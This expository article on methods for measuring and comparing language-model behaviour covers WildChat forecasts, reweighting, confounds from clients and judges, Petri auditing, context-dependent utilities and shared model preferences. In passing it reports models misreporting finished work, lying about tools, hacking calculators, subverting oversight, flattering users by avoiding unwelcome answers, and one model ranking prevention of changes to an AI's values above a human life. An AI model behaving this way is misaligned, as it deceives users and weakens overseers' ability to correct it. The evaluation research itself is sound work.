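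That accuracy is clearly better than chance but too low to settle a close comparison. Some of the mistakes probably involve models whose real rates were almost equal, where the order hardly matters. WildChat did reveal at least one behavior specific to a single model. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on these old conversations at about the same rate as in real use, although the models that originally produced the replies did not behave this way.

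Rates predicted from WildChat were less accurate than those predicted from recent private traffic. In the companion study, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own conversations. Over all five models, 95% of WildChat's predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That margin is wide for a forecast, but the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, so a rough estimate can still distinguish a common failure from a rare one.

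Predictions from WildChat were least accurate for six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools, misreporting finished work and promising to carry on in the background. Errors on these six were about 37 times as large as on the other behaviours. A few very large errors must account for much of that figure, since 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11. Still, the pattern is expected, because short conversations give a model little chance to misreport the results of a long job. About two-thirds of the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

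Outside researchers would have a harder time than OpenAI did. OpenAI's judge could read the models' chains of thought, which the company doesn't publish. Without them, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, and the error for concealed uncertainty rose much more. OpenAI also ran the models with the same safety software as ChatGPT, which outside researchers may not have. All five models came from OpenAI, whose chatbots also produced WildChat. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether the dataset predicts other companies' models equally well. Those companies could find out by running the same test on their own traffic.

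### Reweighting to another population

If the missing prompts are merely too rare in the data, a researcher can give the ones that are there more weight. Suppose A gives unrequested warnings more often than B, by 1 point on coding and 6 points on advice. An arena's prompts are 80% coding, but the population of interest mostly wants advice:

| | Coding | Advice | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
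| Difference between A and B | 1 point | 6 points | |
| Arena | 80% | 20% | 2.0 points |
| Population of interest | 30% | 70% | 4.5 points |

The researcher gets the 4.5 points from the arena's data by weighting each coding prompt by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and each advice prompt by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5.

Reweighting makes the result less precise, because most of it now depends on a small part of the data. If the differences vary as much within coding as within advice, 1,000 arena prompts with these weights are as informative as about 390 prompts drawn in the right proportions. A researcher who knows the population in advance would do better to sample more advice prompts from the start.

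Reweighting assumes that advice prompts on the arena resemble advice prompts elsewhere. They may differ if visitors to the arena invent dilemmas to test the models. If the difference on real requests for advice were 3 points instead of 6, the population's average would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4, and reweighting would have made a nearly correct estimate much less accurate.

Categories that are too broad can distort the result in a similar way. Suppose a researcher reweights the Australian conversations so that 37.3% are about work, as in ChatGPT worldwide, instead of 61.1%. In the Australian subset, people are chatting or expressing themselves in 41% of non-work conversations, compared with 11% worldwide. Giving non-work conversations more weight would therefore raise the share of self-expression from 16.7% to about 26%, even further from the worldwide share of 7.5%. The sample would match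 the target on work but contain too much self-expression, which may well affect how warm or cautious a model sounds. Weighting by topic as well as work would fix this mismatch but might leave others.

Weighting also requires data about the prompts or the people who wrote them. The French arena collects no information on age, occupation or education, to protect privacy and make the site easy to use. A researcher can weight its data by topic, but can't tell whether teenagers and pensioners ask for advice in the same way.

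### Work that nobody outside can see

No weight can bring back a kind of prompt that is missing altogether. Suppose 40% of the population's requests are confidential work, like the warning to the nurse, and none of it appears in the arena. The other 60% has the mix in the table, with an average difference of 4.5 points. Over the whole population, the difference is

D = 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × d = 2.7 + 0.4 · d

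where d is the unknown difference on confidential work. The data give no information about d, so the result depends on what one is prepared to assume:

| Assumption about d | Possible values of D |
|---|---|
| None (−100 to +100 points) | −37.3 to +42.7 points |
| At most 10 points either way | −1.3 to +6.7 points |
| Between 0 and 10 points | +2.7 to +6.7 points |

Without any assumption about the missing prompts, the bounds are too wide to be useful. It is often more helpful to ask how unusual those prompts would have to be to overturn the result. Here, D is negative only if d is below −6.75. B would have to give more unrequested warnings than A on confidential work, by nearly 7 points, despite giving fewer on both coding and advice. People who know the models can judge whether that is plausible. Such a reversal would be easier to believe if someone wanted to extend a comparison of chat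 prompts to agents.

A modest amount of new data would help more than any assumption. Termignon and colleagues propose specialised arenas for fields such as public administration, with selected participants and restricted access to the data. A hospital or law firm could also run both models on its own requests and release only the two rates. If the models disagreed on a fifth of 1,000 such requests, the 95% margin of error for d would be about 2.8 points, which adds only 1.1 points of uncertainty to D. One hospital's requests don't represent all confidential work, so several organisations would have to do this before the margin meant much for the whole population.

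## When is a difference between models a preference?

Suppose models A and B respond to the same 1,000 requests for career advice, and A recommends the safer option 10 percentage points more often than B. With enough prompts and repeated runs, this result shows that the models tend to answer differently. Saying that A *prefers* caution also claims that a stable disposition in A caused the difference and would cause it again in other settings.

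Model A may give more cautious advice than model B without having a preference for caution. It may have had instructions to be careful, or its caution may disappear when people ask for the same advice in another form. A comparison can also miss a preference, because if both models strongly favour caution, the difference between them is close to zero.

### Other explanations for the same difference

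| Possible cause | How it could make A look more cautious | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | B doesn't notice the risk in the bolder option | Ask both models to list the risks, and compare them where both succeed |
| System prompt | A's standing instructions tell it to be careful | Run both models with the same system prompt, then with none |
| Safety filter | Separate software replaces some of A's responses with a warning | Record when the filter acts, or run the model without it |
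| Sampling and reasoning settings | A reasons before responding and B doesn't | Repeat the comparison at several settings |
| Written policy | A's developer trained it to follow a rule about financial risk | Read the policy, then test situations it doesn't cover |
| Biased judge | The judge mistakes A's formal style for caution | Add a judge from another company, and people who don't know which model wrote what |

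A model's lack of ability can look like a preference. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, measured how varied the responses of 23 open models are in 13 languages. Responses from two of the smallest, Gemma 3 270M and Gemma 3 1B, seemed unusually varied in Japanese and Basque. When the researchers read these responses, they found incoherent strings, which resemble each other less than good answers do.

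The software a researcher uses to reach a model can matter as much as the choice of model. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas with no right answer and asked for a single-letter answer, 40 times per dilemma. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's command-line client and directly through the API. The model's chance of choosing a given option differed by 0.31 on average between the two, and on four dilemmas it favoured opposite options.

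Adding a typical agent's instructions to the direct connection, to test the system prompt alone, moved Opus's choices by 0.17 and Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.13. It also ended Opus's refusals to reply with one letter, which had made up 85 of 720 responses. But the added instructions didn't reproduce the client's results, so the cause of the full 0.31 remains unknown. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 barely changed between two clients (0.008) but moved by about 0.25 in a third. If a researcher runs each company's model through that company's usual client, some of the difference between the models may come from the clients.

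Reasoning settings can create a false appearance of neutrality. Researchers usually swap the order of the options in half the runs, so that a habit of choosing the first one doesn't count as a preference. But a model that always answers "B" will then choose each option exactly half the time. Won and colleagues measured how firmly a model chooses by averaging

2 · |p − 0.5|

over the dilemmas, where p is the chance of choosing one particular option. The score is 0 for an even split and 1 for a model that always makes the same choice. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.06 through a client that left it little room to reason, and it favoured the same letter in both orders on all 18 dilemmas. With reasoning on, it did so on only four and scored 0.63. The low score had measured a habit about letters and nothing about values.

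Their remedy is to count how often the favoured letter stays the same when the options are swapped. An indifferent model will sometimes seem to choose by letter. With 20 answers in each order, it has a favoured letter in both orders 68% of the time, and the two letters match in half of those cases, or about 6 of the 18 dilemmas. Opus's 11 through the client is probably more than chance, but Sonnet's 9 may not be.

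Some differences remain after this check. Dilemmas on which the two models took opposite sides accounted for 73–88% of the measured difference between Grok-3 and each of five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. A letter habit can't produce that pattern. The disagreements look real, although the exact shares are uncertain with only 18 dilemmas.

Unlike the other items in the table, a written policy may explain why a model has a preference without showing that the preference isn't real. If a developer puts a rule in the system prompt or a filter, the model may drop the behaviour when someone removes the rule. But a model trained to follow the rule everywhere has acquired a stable disposition, and the policy is just the source of it. For example, Anthropic trains Claude on character traits that include political even-handedness. If Claude is more even-handed than another model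 on identical prompts, that training is the likely reason, and the tendency may still be stable.

Anthropic tests for political bias with pairs of requests on one topic from opposing political sides, and a Claude model grades the responses. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the responses to 250 prompts. The two judges differed most on Llama 4. The researchers read the responses and found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one response was polite and neutral but hadn't done what the user asked. A second judge can reveal a disagreement, but someone has to read the responses to find out what it is about.

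### OpenAI's ranking of 15 models

The problem of the judge is worst when a company compares its own models with its rivals'. Sheahan and Carroll, whose tests showed that WildChat roughly predicts how OpenAI's models behave in use, also sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 Thinking graded each response without the name of the model that wrote it. It judged, yes or no, whether the response contained anything misaligned, and gave a short justification and a description of any problem.

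The researchers dropped their list of behaviours for this comparison because companies have different rules about what a model may say, and a list written at OpenAI would have made OpenAI's rules the standard. Without a list, the standard is whatever GPT-5.4 labels as misaligned, and it may still reflect OpenAI's rules because OpenAI trained GPT-5.4.

A model's score is the share of its responses in which the judge found any problem. An invented date counts as much as a deliberate deception, so the score mixes ability with disposition. A model that knows less may rank lower even if it is no more inclined to deceive.

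Sheahan and Carroll compared their ranking with scores from Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic built. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an auditor model acts out a scenario with the model under test over several turns and simulates that model's tools, and a judge model then scores the transcript. In its original release, Petri tested 14 models from 111 starting instructions and drew out deception, attempts to subvert oversight and help with misuse. The scores in OpenAI's comparison come from a chart in Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Some points had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll used release dates to work out which models they represented.

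Eleven models appear in both rankings. The rank correlation is 0.973, and the two methods agree on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs. Moving one model by two places in one of two identical rankings would give the same figures.

The agreement is surprising, since most of the WildChat conversations are short and ordinary while Petri's scenarios are invented and high-stakes. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't choose between them. Ordinary chats may reveal a general level of safety that carries over to serious situations. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as complying too readily, refusing the wrong things or making up facts, so that both methods measure general quality. In the second case, the agreement would be weak evidence of how the models behave when the stakes are high.

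Release dates probably explain some of the agreement too. Newer models tend to do better in both sets of scores, and any two measures that improve over time will agree about most pairs of an old and a new model. A harder test would use only models released within a few months of each other and compare the WildChat ranking with Petri's scores for single behaviours such as deception. The current ranking shows which models GPT-5.4 objected to less, but it doesn't identify a preference in any of them.

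The paper acknowledges that GPT-5.4, the judge, may rate responses from OpenAI's models as more acceptable, even when it doesn't know which model wrote them, because those models share policies and safety measures. When o3 judged the responses instead, only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on GPT-5.4 alone, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and may have the same bias.

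The agreement with Petri is better evidence. If GPT-5.4 had lifted OpenAI's models several places above their rivals, the two rankings would have disagreed on more than two pairs. This argument doesn't cover the four models missing from Leike's chart, or a bias that widens the gaps between models without changing their order. A researcher could measure the bias directly by having a model from each of the four companies judge the same responses. Suppose an OpenAI judge objected to 2% of OpenAI's responses and 4% of Anthropic's, and a Claude judge objected to 3% of each. Only the OpenAI judge would have found a gap between the companies, and people would have to read a sample of the responses to determine which judge was more accurate.

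Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people will see its results as neutral. A neutral owner helps, but someone still has to choose the judge model, and every strong candidate comes from an AI developer.

### Does the difference survive a change of context?

Suppose every check in the table comes out clean, and A really is 10 points more cautious than B on average. The average could still hide two very different situations:

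| A's caution minus B's | News article | Reddit post | School essay | Video script | Plain question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 10 points |
| Case 2 | 30 | −5 | 20 | −8 | 13 | 10 points |

In case 1, it is natural to say A prefers caution more than B does. In case 2, the answer depends on what people are writing, so a different mix of tasks could reverse it.

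*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models' choices depend on these five contexts. The study collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models: two sizes of Llama 3, a Qwen3 model, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A line above each question named the writing task, and a line after the options instructed the model to reason within that task before choosing. Half the questions listed the options in reverse order.

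In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. For each model, trait and pair of contexts, the researchers tested whether the choices differed. They then made similar tests of rephrased questions and different temperatures on the larger Llama model:

| What changed (Llama 3.3 70B) | Significant differences | Expected by chance |
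|---|---|---|
| Writing task | 22 of 60 (37%) | 3 |
| Wording of the question | 3 of 30 (10%) | 1.5 |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) | 7.5 |

Changing the temperature had no detectable effect, and rewording the question had little. A researcher who ran only those two checks would have concluded that the model's preferences were stable.

The second experiment covered 50 outcomes, including lives saved in different regions, sums of money, animals rescued and the model's own shutdown. Trhlik and colleagues used the choices in each context to estimate a utility μ for every outcome, with "no change" fixed at zero. The exchange rate between outcomes A and B is |μ_A / μ_B|. If saving a life has a utility of 3 and a gift of money has a utility of 1.5, saving the life is worth two such gifts.

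Averaged over the models, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest for the median pair of outcomes, so a life worth two gifts in one context could be worth nearly five in another. The ratio ranged from 1.69 for the smaller Llama to 3.68 for Claude. For six of seven world regions, preventing a change to an AI's values ranked above preventing one death there when Claude wrote a school essay. When Claude wrote a news article, a Reddit post or a reply to a plain question, preventing the change did not rank higher for any region.

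The figure of 2.47 somewhat overstates the typical shift between two contexts, which was 1.55-fold. The highest of five estimates will exceed the lowest even if the true rate never changes. Ratios also vary widely when an outcome's utility is close to zero, which may explain why some pairs shifted more than 30-fold.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues argued that large models develop coherent values of their own, which survive translation, rephrasing and reordered options. Trhlik and colleagues were responding to that view, and their results support part of it. Rankings of the 50 outcomes in two different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96. Whatever the models were writing, they ranked saving lives above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it. But models from different companies also agree on this broad ordering, so it doesn't help much in telling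 them apart. The finer rankings within a category, such as whose lives come first, were less stable.

The opposing view is that a model has a preference only within a particular context, and that a plain question is one such context. Compared with their averages, all five models leaned further towards the richer countries of the Global North when answering plain questions, and further towards the Global South when writing video scripts. A test that uses only plain questions would therefore describe one end of their range.

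These views disagree less than they seem to. Someone can be consistently blunt with friends and tactful at work, and both habits are part of their character. Similarly, if Claude always ranks debt outcomes higher when writing for Reddit, that is a stable fact about Claude, and a claim about it only has to name the context. However, the exchange rates rule out a single number for how much a model values a life.

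Trhlik and colleagues also leave open whether a model writing a Reddit post is guessing what the user wants the post to argue. If so, its choice would reflect the expected reader or author more than any value of its own. One could test this by keeping the writing task fixed and varying the opinion the user has expressed. If the choice follows that opinion, it is weak evidence of what the model favours.

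The most relevant result for comparing models comes from a smaller experiment in the same study. Nine models each wrote 2,500 texts on 100 topics across the five contexts, and the researchers scored the texts for six emotions and five personality traits. They then ranked the models on each trait in each context. The average agreement between contexts was 0.66, where 1 means identical rankings. The models were also nearly tied, with a median difference of 0.3 percentage points, so small shifts could reorder them. Before calling a difference a preference, a researcher should check that it is large compared with how much it varies between contexts.

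### Preferences that every model shares

If both models steer away from an awkward subject 90% of the time, the difference between them is zero, just as it would be if neither ever did. A same-prompt comparison can't distinguish these cases unless it also reports each model's rate. Even then, a rate of 90% might not reflect a preference, because anyone given the same prompts might steer away as often.

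Wang and colleagues, who had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform them, avoided this problem because each choice had a natural baseline. A model with no preference between two tasks should choose each half the time, so a departure from 50% counts as a preference even if all 20 models depart from it in the same way.

One of their experiments used 200 questions in ten categories. Nine categories came from Quora. The researchers built the tenth, "leisure", by letting models write freely and then writing questions that would elicit that kind of text. Each model saw 900 pairs of questions from different categories. For each pair, it named the question it would answer, then answered it.

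Nearly every model ranked the leisure questions first. Among the real questions, the models favoured explaining concepts and troubleshooting, and all 20 avoided recommending products and making ethical judgements. The gap between a model's top and bottom categories was typically over 600 points, which means the model would choose the top one about 97% of the time. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, which Wang and colleagues call covert sycophancy.

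The category rankings of a typical pair of models had a correlation of 0.79, partly because of the leisure category. If two models both rank leisure first and their rankings correlate at 0.79 over all ten categories, the correlation over the nine real ones is 0.71. That is still a lot of agreement between models from ten different providers, and subtracting one model's results from another's removes all of it.

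Fixed prompts also hide these preferences because they don't let a model choose between tasks. A user who asks for product recommendations will get them even from a model that would have picked another question 19 times out of 20. The preference might show indirectly if the model puts less work into tasks it would avoid. Letting models leave a conversation gives them one choice, but no way to indicate which task they would pick instead.

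Models agree less on work tasks from 44 occupations, where the correlations were around 0.5 to 0.6 and a few pairs of models showed no agreement. When Wang and colleagues let the models write about anything, a model judge labelled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative", and memory was the most common subject. When the models had web search and a computer, they chose different activities. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Weaker models often got confused by the tools and quit early, which is better explained by a lack of ability than by a preference for stopping.

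Some of the shared preferences are hard to trace to a developer's policy. When tasks were the same length, models chose the shorter version more readily for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones. Companies have little reason to train that in, because customers want help with tedious work. Wang and colleagues therefore call such preferences emergent. However, they couldn't test the models before the final stages of training, so they can't say which stage produced these preferences.

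The labels are another weak point because models also prefer well-written questions. If questions about concepts happen to be better written than requests for recommendations, writing quality could explain some of the ranking. The study also didn't ask people to make the same choices. Many people would probably rather explain how tides work than choose a stranger's phone, and if so, the ranking reflects the questions more than anything specific to AI.

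### How similar would people's answers be?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and found that different models respond to them in very similar ways. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

In one test, Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each write 50 responses to every request. For each request, they picked the 50 most similar responses and counted how many models had written them, which averaged about eight. If every model had a completely distinct style, all 50 would have come from one model.

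They also measured similarity with *embeddings*, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The *cosine similarity* of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Many pairs of responses to the same request scored above 0.8. The median for responses to different requests was 0.11, so 0.8 looked very high.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that this reference point is far too easy to beat. Any two sensible answers to one question share a subject, a language and much of their vocabulary. So they took the original responses and looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They separated the ideas in two ways, by having Claude Fable 5 read the responses and by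 grouping the embeddings automatically:

| Pairs of responses to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, separated by Claude | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, separated by grouping | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues reported | 81% | 61% |

Between a fifth and a third of pairs with different ideas passed the 0.8 threshold, so a high score often means only that two responses answer the same question. But the original pairs passed the threshold two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains.

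The remaining excess is hard to interpret because the stricter reference point can be too high or too low. It comes from models' responses, so it includes any style that all the models share, which hides some real similarity between them. It also excludes pairs with the same idea, but people would sometimes have the same idea too, so part of the excess may be normal.

The river metaphor is ambiguous in the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues found it in 80.5% of 750 new responses from 15 models, and in 90.2% of the original responses they could check. The responses do concentrate on this metaphor, but it is also among the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues also calculate that the count of eight models would be about 22 if the responses gave no indication of which model wrote them. Eight lies between the extremes, and nobody knows what number 25 independent people would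 produce.

The wording of the request also matters. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for more original metaphors, the share of classifiable responses with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest wordings, but the number of different ideas hardly rose. So part of what the models share is a default that a short instruction can change.

Human answers to the same prompts would separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that most of the paid participants had used a language model to write theirs. Davey and colleagues used answers that volunteers had written for an earlier project, with about three people per prompt. They compared these with 50 responses from each of 23 models to the same 390 prompts:

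| Two responses to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From one model, run twice | 0.857 |
| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

Answers from two people to the same prompt have a similarity of 0.657, so most of the similarity between models comes from the prompt. Answers from two different models score 0.093 higher. This excess appeared in all 13 languages except Basque, which the models translate into poorly.

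Length could account for some of the difference, because the models' responses were about four times as long as people's. Cutting all responses to 500 characters hardly changed the gap between repeated runs of one model and the human answers, but Davey and colleagues didn't repeat this check for pairs of different models. They also tested only open models.

Other comparisons with people found a difference in the same direction. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave models and people tests of creativity. The models' answers varied less than people's, even when the researchers kept only one-word answers, which leave no room for differences in length or layout. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared ratings of how strongly people in different cultures would express an emotion. The average correlation was 0.72 between two models' ratings and 0.47 between a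 model's ratings and people's. Models probably share tendencies that people don't, although the effect is smaller than the original threshold suggested.

The same baseline works for any behaviour that a judge can count. Let h(x) be the share of people whose answer to prompt x would show it, and s̄(x) the average of the models' own shares, s_m(x). Then for each model m

s_m(x) − h(x) = [ s̄(x) − h(x) ] + [ s_m(x) − s̄(x) ]

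The first bracket is the tendency the models share, relative to people, and the second is how model m differs from the models' average. Suppose someone asks whether two painkillers are safe together. Model A tells the user to see a doctor in 70% of its responses and model B in 66%, while 30% of people would do so. The models' average is 68%, so the shared part is 38 points, and A and B each differ from the average by 2 points. Comparing only the two models would show the 4-point difference between them but not the 38-point difference from people.

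The answer depends on which people supply the baseline. If they were pharmacists, and 65% of them sent the user to a doctor, the shared part would shrink to 3 points. Friends giving advice would be a poor baseline for a model that thousands of strangers consult, so it makes sense to recruit people who do the model's job and have them answer at a similar length, without help from a chatbot. To find out where a shared tendency comes from, a researcher would also need responses from the models before their developers trained them to act as assistants, and companies rarely release those versions of their leading models.
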